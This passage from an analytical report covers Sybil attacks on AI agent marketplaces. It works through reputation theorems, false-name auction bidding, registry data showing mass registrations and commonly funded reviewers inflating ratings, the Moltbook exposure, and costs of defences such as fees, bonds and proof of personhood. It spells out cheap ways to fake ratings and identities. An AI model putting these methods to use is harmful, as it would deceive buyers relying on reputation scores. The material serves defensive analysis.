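The only remedy within the model is to put newcomers at a disadvantage. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by dealing fairly with established players, who sometimes cheat them. A cheat who takes a new name has to go through this again, which cancels out the gain from cheating.

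These dues are wasteful. Compared with a fair deal, the newcomer is 2 worse off and the established player is only 1 better off, so a gain of 1 disappears. Ignoring mistakes, the average gain per player per round in a large market falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α)

If 10% of players leave each round, established players need to cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet, and the market loses about 5.3% of its possible gains. At 20% turnover, the loss is 11.1%. This is worrying for agent markets, where many participants may be short-lived. However, short-lived agents could avoid being treated as newcomers each time if they inherited their principal's reputation.

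Honest newcomers bear the burden. The average player recovers half of its dues later by exploiting other newcomers, but one that leaves early may recover nothing. Friedman and Resnick found milder versions of this in real markets. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and newcomers to an online market for trading cards had to send their card first and hope the other person would send one back. A translation agent without a record might have to deliver its work before the customer pays.

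A gentler rule would distrust newcomers only when somebody cheated in the previous round. This works if nobody makes mistakes, but in a large market somebody presses the wrong key or loses a connection in almost every round, so newcomers would almost always be distrusted. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market with a small rate of mistakes or malicious behaviour, no stable arrangement does significantly better than dues. The proof covers turnover below 30% a round.

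It also assumes that names are free and replaceable. An entry fee can replace dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor honest players. Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary certifies only one such name per person for a particular market, signing it without seeing it. This is like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.

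Players can then distrust anyone without a lifetime name and treat honest newcomers well, which restores nearly full cooperation. But the market again depends on an authority that can tell people apart, which is also what proof of personhood is meant to do. An operator with one lifetime name could still run many agents, as long as they all shared its reputation.

### Praise from invented customers

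An operator can manufacture a good reputation as well as escape a bad one. Most rating systems try to limit this by giving more weight to reviews from agents that have good reviews. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no such weighting works if the scoring is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are. If two agents swap names under symmetric scoring, their scores swap too.

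The proof uses the following attack. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 agents and the attacker ranks 900th. The attacker creates 1,000 new identities, one for each agent, and has them rate one another exactly as the originals do. If the seventh-ranked agent gave the top agent a glowing review, the seventh agent's copy gives the top agent's copy the same review. The two halves of the marketplace now look identical, so a symmetric scoring rule has to give each copy the same score as its original. The attacker therefore owns an identity that ties for first place.

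A rule that gives everybody the same score is immune but useless. The theorem also concerns a fixed snapshot of ratings, so it doesn't cover rules that consider when each rating arrived. A marketplace could spot 1,000 agents that all appeared on one afternoon, but an operator that builds its false histories slowly would be harder to catch.

The more important way out is to give up symmetry and score agents from a particular starting point. The architects could start with agents they have dealt with themselves and treat each record of satisfactory work as a pipe that gets wider with more work. An unfamiliar agent's score is the largest flow that can reach that agent from the architects. False identities can't widen the pipes that lead into their group, however wide they make the pipes among themselves.

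*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out a gap in this defence. No false identity can outscore the attacker's original identity, but many can match its score, because the method scores each one separately. Suppose the attacker does $60 of honest work for somebody the architects trust, then links 1,000 false identities to itself. Each could have a score of 60. If the architects were willing to prepay each agent up to its score, they would be risking $60,000 on the basis of $60 of work.

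Stannat and colleagues therefore divide the total score of all the attacker's identities by what its honest work earned. They call a system resistant if this ratio stays finite however many identities the attacker adds, so that taking unlimited work from others would require contributing unlimited work. Using this approach, they found a flaw in a broader impossibility theorem by Seuken and Parkes, who had treated the attacker's contribution as zero. Stannat and colleagues, who report that Seuken and Parkes agreed, then proved two other impossibility results with different requirements. Whether Sybil-resistant reputation is possible therefore depends on what a system rewards and what counts as a successful attack.

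### False names in an auction

Bidding under several names in an auction can help a bidder who needs to win several items together, even though bidding against oneself normally raises the price.

Suppose a cloud company auctions two hours on a specialised machine, and two agents each have a job that needs both hours, so a single hour is worth nothing to either. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo that fits this case, the pair is worth $100 to the first agent and $80 to the second. The auction accepts the combination of bids with the highest total, and each winner pays the smallest amount it could have bid and still won. If each agent uses one name, the first agent wins both hours and pays $80.

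The second agent can do better by bidding under two names. It bids $80 for the first hour under one name and $80 for the second hour under the other, and the combined $160 beats the rival's $100. Either bid could have been as low as $20 and still won, because $20 plus the other bid's $80 matches the rival's $100. The agent therefore pays $20 for each hour.

| | One name per agent | Second agent uses two names |
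|---|---|---|
| Winner of both hours | First agent | Second agent |
| Value to the winner | $100 | $80 |
| Price paid to the seller | $80 | $40 |
| Winner's gain | $20 | $40 |

The seller loses $40, and the machine goes to the less valuable job. When each agent can use only one name, nobody in this auction has a reason to lie about what the hours are worth, so its designers could reasonably have considered it safe.

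Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved in 2004 that changing the payment rule can't fully solve this, according to Conitzer and Yokoo. No auction of several items can always give the items to the bidders who value them most and also ensure that nobody gains by using extra names. The theorem assumes that bidders can create names freely and may value combinations of items in any way.

The original auction is safe from false names if items become less useful to a bidder the more of them it already has, but people often hold combined auctions because some items are worth more together. The seller can instead offer both hours as a single lot to the highest bidder at the second-highest price. A second name can then only raise the price, but the hours may not go to the agents that value them most. If two other agents would each pay $70 for a single hour, selling to them separately would create $140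 of value, whereas the single lot goes to the agent that values the pair at $100.

Conitzer's partial checks work here too. For every set of bids that one party could profitably have made under several names, the organiser asks the bidders using at least two of those names to identify themselves. In the machine auction, it would check both winning names and would not need to check the first agent. The second agent can identify itself under only one name, so it loses the other hour and the trick fails.

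## What the records of open agent registries show

Douceur and later theorists worked out what an operator with many identities could do. Some registries of AI agents are public, so researchers can now also measure operators' actual behavior.

One set of registries follows Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard meant to help agents find and trust strangers from other organisations. It defines three registries on a blockchain:

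- The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and records which wallet owns it. (A wallet is a blockchain account that a private key controls.) The owner can add a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services.
- The *reputation registry* stores ratings. Each consists of a number and up to two labels for what the number measures.
- The *validation registry* is for independent checks of an agent's work.

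Anyone can register an agent by paying a small transaction fee, without needing approval. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 173,473 registrations and about 155,300 ratings recorded on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the launch of the registries, in late January and early February 2026, to 13 May. They found no validation registry in operation, so a buyer checking an unfamiliar agent could consult only identities and ratings.

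### How many registrations lead to a usable agent

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

The last row amounts to roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of all registrations. The method only tests whether an agent's file lists a service, although the study's abstract describes these services as live. An agent whose service went offline in March would still count if its file was available in May, so the share that a buyer could use may be lower. The test also excludes services from files that break the required format, but including them raises the shares only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%.

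An owner may leave a registration empty to reserve an identity before the agent is ready, so an empty registration isn't necessarily dishonest. Few owners seem to come back to add a file, though. On each blockchain, most of those who added a file later did so within a day.

Ownership is harder to interpret. The top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. Ownership on BNB Smart Chain may be more concentrated than that, because a single description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", covers 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that chain. Wallet counts can't show whether these agents belong to thousands of customers of one product or to one operator who opened a new wallet for each agent.

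A wallet that registers thousands of agents may also be acting for other people. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

Bulk registration began on the first day. Liu (2026) found in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* that the first 10,000 agents appeared within 7.7 hours and belonged to 394 wallets. Only 72 of the agents linked to a file that Liu's software could read.

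The registries have grown since then. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains on 3 August. Most of the identities were on BNB Smart Chain, which had 62% of them but only 2% of the ratings, while Base had 10% of the identities and 79% of the ratings.

The exact size of these registries is uncertain because the two counts are inconsistent. Jin and colleagues report 40,591 identities on Base in August, about 10,000 fewer than Xiong and colleagues found in May. Their totals for Ethereum identities and BNB Smart Chain ratings are also lower, though totals shouldn't fall in a registry that keeps every entry. Xiong and colleagues used the registries' own event records, whereas Jin and colleagues took totals from a public interface that may omit some entries.

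Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, look beyond the number of registrations and assess agents on Ethereum by several layers of evidence, including declared services, ratings and transfers. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, describes a large fraction of registered agents as inactive or barely used "zombies".

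### The price of a good score

The reputation registry enforces one rule against self-praise, which bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it. An owner can get around this by opening another wallet.

Suppose the translation agent in Lyon has n ratings with an average of m, and the architects' agent hires only sellers whose average is at least τ. The seller adds k ratings at the maximum, v<sub>max</sub>, which makes the new average

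(nm + kv<sub>max</sub>) / (n + k)

Requiring this to be at least τ and solving for k gives the number of top ratings the seller needs:

k = n(τ − m) / (v<sub>max</sub> − τ), rounded up

A seller with ten ratings averaging 80 needs k = 10 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90) = 10 more ratings of 100 to reach a threshold of 90. If the architects raise their threshold to 95, the seller needs 30. A seller with 1,000 ratings averaging 80 would need 1,000 more to reach 90, so a long record means the attack takes more ratings but doesn't prevent it.

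Most agents have far fewer than 1,000 ratings. Rated agents have about two each on Ethereum, four on Base and seven on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to ratings that appear to use a 0–100 scale. The median agent on each blockchain needed one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

The formula assumes a cap of 100 on ratings, but the registry accepts numbers up to 10<sup>38</sup>. A single rating of 190 would lift the Lyon seller's average from 80 to 90. A rival can also use an out-of-range rating to ruin an agent's average. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

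Using the median instead of the average would stop these extreme values, but a seller with ten honest ratings could still control the median by adding eleven false ones.

Posting a rating costs only the transaction fee:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Ten ratings at that fee | $0.55 | $0.042 | $0.027 |

Opening and funding extra wallets would cost the seller a little more, but the seller may not need many. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

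Xiong and colleagues compare these fees with the payments agents received on Base. Among agents to which they could attribute at least one payment, the median total was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. One rating therefore costs about 1/259 of the median total, and ten cost about 1/26.

This comparison shows scale, not likely profit. An agent's past earnings are not the amount a cheat could steal, and the figures omit payments made through shared wallets or an escrow service. Jin and colleagues found that x402 payments on Base averaged only 5.5 cents over 30 days, but a single average sale would still bring in twice the cost of ten false ratings. A buyer could lose much more if its software treats a high score as grounds for a large payment, and *AgentValve* (2026) points out that the registry sets no limit on this.

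The attack works only on a relying party that uses the plain average, which the standard warns against. The standard's summary function requires the caller to name the reviewers whose ratings should count, and the standard leaves more careful scoring to outside services. This is sensible, but it brings back the original problem because the architects have to decide which reviewers are genuine and independent.

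Anyone using the ratings would also have to work out what the numbers mean. On Base, 764 ratings exceed 100, and 730 of those are revenue figures. On Ethereum, some ratings labeled "review" are out of 5 and others are apparently out of 100. Averaging such numbers can give a misleading result even if nobody is cheating.

### Tracing reviewers to a shared source of money

A new wallet is empty, so someone has to send it currency before it can pay a fee. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each reviewer's wallet, and who had first funded that funder. They grouped reviewers whose money came from the same source, including across blockchains, and flagged these groups as Sybil identities. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and recalculated each agent's score.

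| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A few wallets can account for most of a registry's ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total there.

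The most suspicious group is on Base. One operator used a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards. Fifty-six wallets followed the same sequence of eight transactions, ten ratings in a row and no further activity. At the median fee, all 800 ratings would have cost about $2.16. The flagged shares in the table don't count funding by smart contracts, so the method can miss groups like this one.

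Few ratings include any sign that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings mention neither a payment nor a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of transfer that x402 uses.

Reviewers can attach a proof of payment to a rating, but the registry doesn't check it. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed proof and the same share of those without any evidence, so a claimed proof is no reason to trust a rating more.

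### Innocent reasons for a shared funder

Shared funding is evidence of a common operator, but unrelated people can also share a funding source. Someone who buys cryptocurrency on an exchange usually withdraws it from a wallet that the exchange uses for many customers. If two strangers fund their first wallets from the same exchange, the method could put them in one group. Xiong and colleagues exclude funding by smart contracts but describe no similar exclusion for exchanges. Tracing funds back through several wallets makes such accidental links more likely.

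A platform may also give each new user a wallet with a small starting balance, and those users could be real customers with their own opinions. Nookplot shows that platforms do hand out identities this way, but not that they fund reviewers.

The wallets may also belong to one operator who isn't trying to deceive anyone. In Liu's early data, one address wrote 645 of 980 ratings and covered 576 agents, mostly with labels such as "liveness". Liu attributes this to automated monitoring, in which a program checks whether agents respond and publishes the result. The funding test would flag a monitoring service that used several wallets as a Sybil group.

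If operators were buying praise for their agents, removing the flagged ratings should lower those agents' scores. This happens on Ethereum, where the median score of agents that still have other ratings falls by 11 points. The drop is 15.9 points for agents with a valid file and a declared service, and flagged reviewers rated 81% of such agents. The flagged ratings therefore look like promotion of the agents that buyers are most likely to choose.

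On BNB Smart Chain, removing flagged ratings has the opposite effect and raises the median score by 9.1 points. On Base, it raises the median by only 0.2 points. Flagged reviewers rated 98.5% of the 11,800 rated agents on Base that have no link to a file. Much of this activity seems better explained by software that rates every agent it finds than by paid promotion, since buyers would know nothing about the agents being promoted. The records can't rule out that some of these programs are building up a history for later use.

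The motive matters less to a relying party that wants to know how many independent opinions there are. If one operator's software wrote 21,863 ratings, they amount to one opinion, whether or not it is honest. The exchange explanation weakens the study's figures more, because those reviewers would be independent. The percentages in the table are best read as the share of reviewers with a traceable common source of money. The share that a common operator controls could be lower if some reviewers merely used the same exchange, or higher if careful operators fund each wallet from a separate source.

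Xiong and colleagues compared the ratings of 159 agents that were rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, a test that doesn't depend on tracing money. If the ratings measured quality, agents with high scores on one chain should tend to have high scores on the other, but the correlation was only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all of these agents score between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare.

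Xiong and colleagues show that a buyer who relied on the plain average would be easy to fool, and that most ratings on two of the three blockchains come from reviewers who may not be independent. They don't establish whether anyone lost money or whether buyers chose worse agents because of manipulated scores, and they don't measure how many buyers consult the scores at all.

Higher fees may discourage mass rating. A rating costs about 20 times as much on Ethereum as on Base, and the share of ratings flagged on Ethereum is less than half the share on Base. But the comparison covers only three blockchains, which differ in many other ways. Honest reviewers also pay the same fee.

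### Moltbook

On the blockchains, researchers had to infer who was behind each wallet. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026, kept a table of owners in a central database. The security company Wiz discovered that anyone on the internet could read and alter this database, reported the problem to Moltbook on 31 January, and described the database's contents in *Hacking Moltbook*.

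Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents, and its database held about that many access tokens for them, but its table of owners had just over 17,000 entries. Wiz also found that a person could post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request, and that Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions.

An early news report, CTech's *Wiz finds major flaw in Moltbook*, mentions the email addresses of more than 6,000 owners rather than 17,000. The two figures may be compatible if only some of the owners had an email address on file. Wiz counts about 35,000 exposed addresses, of which 29,631 came from a separate list of people who had signed up for a future product. The remaining total, roughly 5,400, is much closer to CTech's figure than to 17,000.

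From these counts, Wiz calculated an average of 88 agents per owner and concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". Fortune (2026) repeated this conclusion. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it.

The average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. If a single script had registered a million of the agents, the remaining owners would have averaged about 29 each. Some agents may have had no owner, because each agent's record included a token for claiming ownership, which suggests that agents were registered first and claimed in a separate step.

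The table of owners lists accounts rather than verified people. One person could have opened several, so there may have been fewer than 17,000 people. Moltbook could not tell a language model from a person with a script, so neither its own figures nor Wiz's could show how many posts came from each.

Wiz's main finding holds without these inferences. Moltbook's published number of agents was about 88 times its number of recorded owners, and the platform did almost nothing to stop one person from adding more agents. The counts themselves may be inaccurate, because outsiders could change the database until Moltbook finished securing it on 1 February.

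## Ways to make extra identities costly

Moltbook did not limit how many agents one person could register, and a false rating on Base cost about a quarter of a cent. An obvious response is to make identities more expensive. The price has to be high enough to stop an attacker who needs many identities, but low enough that honest agents still join.

### The price that deters an attack

Suppose an attack needs k identities, each identity costs c, and the attack brings in a gain of G. An attacker who only wants profit gives up when

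kc > G

so each identity has to cost more than G/k.

In the earlier vote on expelling a seller for leaking documents, 1,000 honest agents vote for expulsion, and the seller needs 1,001 false identities to outvote them. If staying in the marketplace is worth $20,000 to the seller, a yearly fee of $20 per identity looks high enough to deter the attack, because 1,001 identities would cost $20,020.

But honest agents pay the fee too. Suppose the value they get from membership is spread evenly between $0 and $100 a year. A $20 fee drives out the 200 agents that gain less than $20. With 800 honest voters left, the seller needs only 801 identities, which cost $16,020, so the attack is profitable again. The marketplace has to raise the fee to $28 to deter the seller, and at that price it loses 280 honest members.

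At a fee of c dollars, about 1,000 − 10c honest voters remain, so the attack costs c(1,001 − 10c). The cost peaks at about $25,050 when the fee is $50 and half the honest members have left. If the seller stands to gain more than that, no fee deters it, because raising the fee further drives out enough honest voters to lower the total cost of the attack. These figures depend on the assumed values, and a marketplace whose members all gain thousands of dollars could charge much more.

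Fees are even less effective when an attack needs few identities. The architects in Lyon asked three reviewers for a second opinion, so a fee of $28 per identity adds only $84 to the cost of deceiving the architects. The translation company can also reuse its three reviewers on other jobs, so G has to include everything they earn before somebody exposes them.

Ideally, a participant's first identity would be free and every further one expensive. A flat fee charges the same for both.

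### Computing work and stake

Anyone can join a cryptocurrency network under any number of names, so these networks had to deal with false identities from the start. Bitcoin ignores names and counts computing power, using a method called proof of work. Computers race to solve a fingerprint puzzle like the one in Douceur's test, with a batch of new transactions as part of the input. One winning fingerprint from January 2024 began with 19 zeros, which happens about once in 75 billion trillion random tries. The winner adds its batch, called a block, to the shared ledger and collects a reward. In proof of stake, which Ethereum has used since 2022, participants lock up some of the network's currency instead of racing to solve puzzles.

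A participant with 2% of the computing power or stake can expect 2% of the rewards, however many names it uses. Tying influence to resources in this way solves the problem of extra identities in systems where it is acceptable for those with more resources to have more influence. An agent marketplace could weight votes by stake, but then its richest members would decide who gets expelled. The architects also can't use stake to determine whether their three reviewers are independent.

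A marketplace could instead use a computing puzzle as an entry fee. Attackers with specialised chips can solve such puzzles at a much lower cost than honest people with laptops, so the fee burdens honest people more. The puzzle also uses up electricity without raising money for reviewers, as a money fee could. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) cites estimates that Bitcoin consumes 0.3% to 0.8% of the world's electricity.

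### Budish's limit on anonymous trust

Whoever controls most of the computing power in Bitcoin can pay for something and then replace the recent part of the ledger with a version in which the payment never happened. Budish calculates what it takes to deter such an attack:

1. Anyone can join, so participants add computing power until their costs use up the reward. If they run N units and each costs c per block, then Nc = p, where p is the reward for a block.
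2. An attacker has to outpace the honest participants for a while. If that takes as much computing as they do over m blocks, the attack costs mNc. To deter it, this cost must exceed the attacker's gain V.
3. Replacing Nc with p gives mp > V, or p > V/m.

The network has to pay p for every block, about every ten minutes, while an attacker gains V only once. Suppose an attack takes six blocks' worth of computing and could bring in $1 million. The network then has to pay its participants more than $167,000 every ten minutes, or about $8.8 billion a year. If the possible gain rises to $10 million, the yearly cost rises to $88 billion.

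Budish puts the actual payment to Bitcoin's participants at about $250,000 a block in recent years. Assuming the same attack length, that would deter attackers who stand to gain up to $1.5 million.

This kind of security is expensive because the network can't punish attackers afterwards. Budish compares it with guarding a bank. An ordinary bank needs only a few guards because the police and courts, which protect many banks at once, deter most robbers without having to act. An anonymous network has no police or courts, so it always needs enough guards to defeat the largest attack anyone might attempt.

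The attacker may not bear the full cost, because it collects block rewards like any other participant. Budish proves that an attack costs nothing overall if the attacker computes as cheaply as everyone else, the puzzles don't get harder during the attack, and the currency keeps its value. He considers these conditions unrealistic but useful as a benchmark.

Nobody has carried out such an attack on Bitcoin or Ethereum. Budish attributes this to the specialised machines that Bitcoin's participants use. The machines are worth little for anything else, so an attack that destroyed confidence in the currency would also make the attacker's machines lose their value. He estimates that this could make an attack 1,000 to 10,000 times as expensive. But the protection then depends on the currency being able to collapse, and a collapse would hurt every honest user and might appeal to a saboteur.

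Confiscating an attacker's stake would be a more targeted penalty. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) show in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* that a broad class of systems, including Bitcoin, cannot do this without harming honest participants. A class that includes Ethereum can, but only if the attacker holds less than two thirds of the stake and the network can delay withdrawals for longer than any attack lasts. An attacker with a larger share would in effect control the decision to confiscate its own stake.

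A network for AI agents might try to reduce the waste by having participants run AI models for paying customers instead of solving puzzles. In the economic model of *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a majority attack on such a network costs at least as much as one on a Bitcoin-like system, even though customer payments could help fund the attacker. Budish's problem remains, because the cost of an attack is still proportional to the rewards, so more security requires higher rewards.

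This matters mainly when anonymous agents jointly control something valuable, such as a shared investment fund, because the running cost of protecting the fund has to rise in step with its value. It matters little for a $60 translation between two agents.

### Refundable bonds

A bond is money that an agent's operator deposits and gets back unless somebody establishes that the agent misbehaved. An honest operator loses only the interest, while an attacker may lose the whole sum. If the marketplace catches a share q of the false identities before their operator withdraws the money, a bond of B deters the attack when

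kqB > G

If the marketplace in the voting example catches half of the seller's identities and interest is 5% a year, a bond of $41 is enough. The bond costs an honest member about $2 a year in interest, so about 20 of the 1,000 leave, compared with 280 under the fee.

A bond is less attractive against the three reviewers. If they could earn the translation company $6,000 before anyone exposed them, the bond would have to exceed $4,000 each. An honest reviewer would lose $200 a year in interest and might not have $4,000 to deposit. Random audits raise q, which allows smaller bonds.

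The marketplace also has to hold the money long enough. If a leaked document takes six months to surface and operators can withdraw after one month, the bond offers little protection against leaks. Stake-based systems have the same difficulty. Budish describes a proof by Tas and colleagues that no such system can guarantee that a large enough attacker will be penalised before the attacker withdraws its stake.

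Somebody must also decide which agents misbehaved. If the members vote on it, an operator with enough false identities can clear itself and perhaps take other members' bonds. If a company decides, it becomes another trust anchor. If it wrongly seized 5% of honest members' bonds each year, the average cost to them of a $41 bond would roughly double, from $2 to about $4.

Xia and colleagues suggest that bonds or reputation may be acceptable safeguards for lower-risk agents that assist people, while high-stakes autonomous agents need strong cryptographic guarantees. The calculations above support using bonds or reputation for lower-risk agents. For high-stakes agents, however, cryptographic proof of what an agent computed doesn't show which other agents its operator is running.

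### Phone checks and the price of a fake account

Few people have a thousand phone numbers, but most already have one, so asking a new member to enter a code from a text message costs an honest person almost nothing. This comes closer to the ideal of a free first identity.

However, operators can buy these codes in bulk from vendors who run "SIM farms", which hold thousands of phone numbers and receive the codes for their customers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks daily prices for the codes. The underlying study, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025 and what the seller would pay for 1,001 identities.

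| Country of the phone number | One verification | 1,001 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,935 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,243 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

Even at the Japanese price, the seller would spend only a quarter of the $20,000 it stands to gain. It could also choose the cheapest country unless the marketplace required a particular one.

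These prices somewhat understate the cost of a working account. When the researchers tried to verify false US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference comes from the type of phone number. Platforms block many of the cheap virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk, but they struggle to tell a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. If buyers also had to pay for failed attempts, a 21% success rate would raise a 26-cent price to about $1.24.

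Requiring a local phone number seems to make extra accounts somewhat more expensive. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so a campaign aimed at one country's voters needs numbers from that country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pass as belonging to another. This is consistent with political campaigns buying local accounts, though prices alone aren't enough to tell who bought them.

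The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. This suggests that checking documents when people buy a SIM card makes fake accounts more expensive, but the comparison can't separate the effect of those rules from the price of the cards. The index covers only text-message checks. Getting past a marketplace's own document check would probably cost more, but an operator could use stolen documents or pay people to sign up with their own.

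### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is a method of showing that an identity belongs to a human who has not already enrolled. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed credentials with two main properties. An issuer gives each person at most one, and nobody can use it to connect what that person does on different services. One way to build such a system works like this:

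1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer adds a fingerprint of it to a list.
3. When the person joins a service, the phone computes a pseudonym from the secret and the name of the service. It also proves that the secret matches an entry on the list, without revealing which one.
4. If the person tries to join the same service again, the phone produces the same pseudonym, so the service notices the repeat.

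World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, is the best-known deployment. A camera called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and software compares a code derived from the image with the codes of people already enrolled.

Uniqueness checks become harder as more people enrol, because the system must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Suppose the biometric codes of two different people match once in a billion comparisons. The system then wrongly rejects about 1% of newcomers when 10 million people are enrolled, and about 63% when a billion are. A worldwide system therefore needs an extremely precise measurement, which is one reason to use irises rather than faces.

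Several issuers can share the work of issuing credentials, but one person could hold a credential from each unless the issuers compare records. That is still far better than letting one person hold an unlimited number, and Adler and colleagues aim to limit false identities rather than eliminate them.

Proof of personhood is also vulnerable to people selling or renting out their credentials. In 2023, news reports described buyers in China paying around $30 for World ID credentials that people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya had registered. At that price, 1,001 identities would cost the seller trying to win the vote about $30,000, more than it would gain from winning, but three reviewer identities would cost the translation company only about $90.

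Issuers can make credentials harder to sell by having them expire or by periodically asking for a new face scan. A buyer then needs the original person's continuing help, which raises the price but doesn't prevent people from renting themselves out. Those who need the money most are the most likely to accept. Since nobody can get a second credential from the same issuer, these people may lose access to services they later want to use.

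### Why one per person does not become one per agent

Proof of personhood works because nobody can copy a human body, but an operator can copy software at almost no cost. If an operator starts 1,000 copies of an agent, a rule of "one identity per agent" could allow one identity or 1,000, depending on how agents are counted. Counting them by their code would treat unrelated customers of the same product as a single participant, while counting them by their cryptographic keys would let every operator create as many identities as it likes.

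Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues run into this problem in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (October 2026), which proposes a way to make agents accountable. They give each agent an identifier derived from its own key and record a fingerprint of its model. They accept that many agents may share a fingerprint, so only the key distinguishes them.

Their theorem called "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance" covers only impersonation, as they explain. An attacker without an agent's private key has a negligible chance of passing as that agent, but the theorem does not rule out the attacker creating a million agents of its own. They rely on the blockchain's registration fees to prevent that, which they say make mass registration prohibitively expensive.

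Measurements of another system suggest that the fees may be too low. Lin and colleagues found that registering one agent took 507,763 units of gas, the measure of computing that Ethereum charges for. Assuming a unit costs a billionth of an ether and an ether costs $3,000, the registration costs about $1.52. The seller's 1,001 identities would cost about $1,525, far below the $20,000 at stake. Gas can become many times more expensive when the network is busy, but honest agents pay the higher price too.

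### Binding each agent to a verified principal

If agents can't be unique, a marketplace can count the people and companies behind them instead. In the system built by Lin and colleagues, each verified user has a record on a blockchain that lists the user's agents, and each agent's record names its owner. A user can register any number of agents, so the translation company could still run 200 agents for 200 clients. The architects could check whether their three reviewers have the same owner, and a marketplace could allow one vote per owner.

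This approach could also avoid the cost that Budish describes. When a principal is real and within reach of a court, the threat of punishment deters attacks without continuous spending that matches the stakes. Budish points out that people also behave well to protect valuable relationships. A company that expects $100,000 in future profit from a marketplace has little reason to risk it by cheating on a $60 job. But this incentive works only if the company can't return under another name.

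Linking an agent to its principal is only useful if the principal is hard to invent. Lin and colleagues have users prove to the blockchain, without revealing who they are, facts such as being over 18, not being under sanctions or having passed an institution's identity check. None of these facts shows that the person hasn't already enrolled through another institution.

The system also checks that the right person is operating the agent. Software turns a picture of the operator's face into 128 numbers, compares them with a stored set, and produces a cryptographic proof that the two sets are similar enough. This should make rented identities less convenient. However, the proof doesn't show that a camera has just produced the numbers, so an operator who controls the machine could resubmit the stored set unless the camera provides signed evidence of a new picture.

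Ramil and colleagues record who owns an agent and what the owner allows it to do. In their example, Alice signs a statement that lets her agent make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. She can't later deny signing it, and other parties can reject trades outside those limits. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that an owner may use a pseudonym, and that the protocol can prove who is liable but can't make anyone pay more than the collateral already locked up. If "Alice" is only a newly created key, the proof leads to an owner nobody can find.

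### Know Your Agent services

Banks must verify their customers under "know your customer" rules. Know Your Agent services extend this to software by checking which agent is making a payment and whether its principal has authorised it. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reported on two pilots in November 2026.

One live pilot involves the card network Visa and two business payment companies, BILL and Billtrust. When a buyer's agent starts to pay an approved invoice, Billtrust uses Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent. The agent can then have BILL complete the payment.

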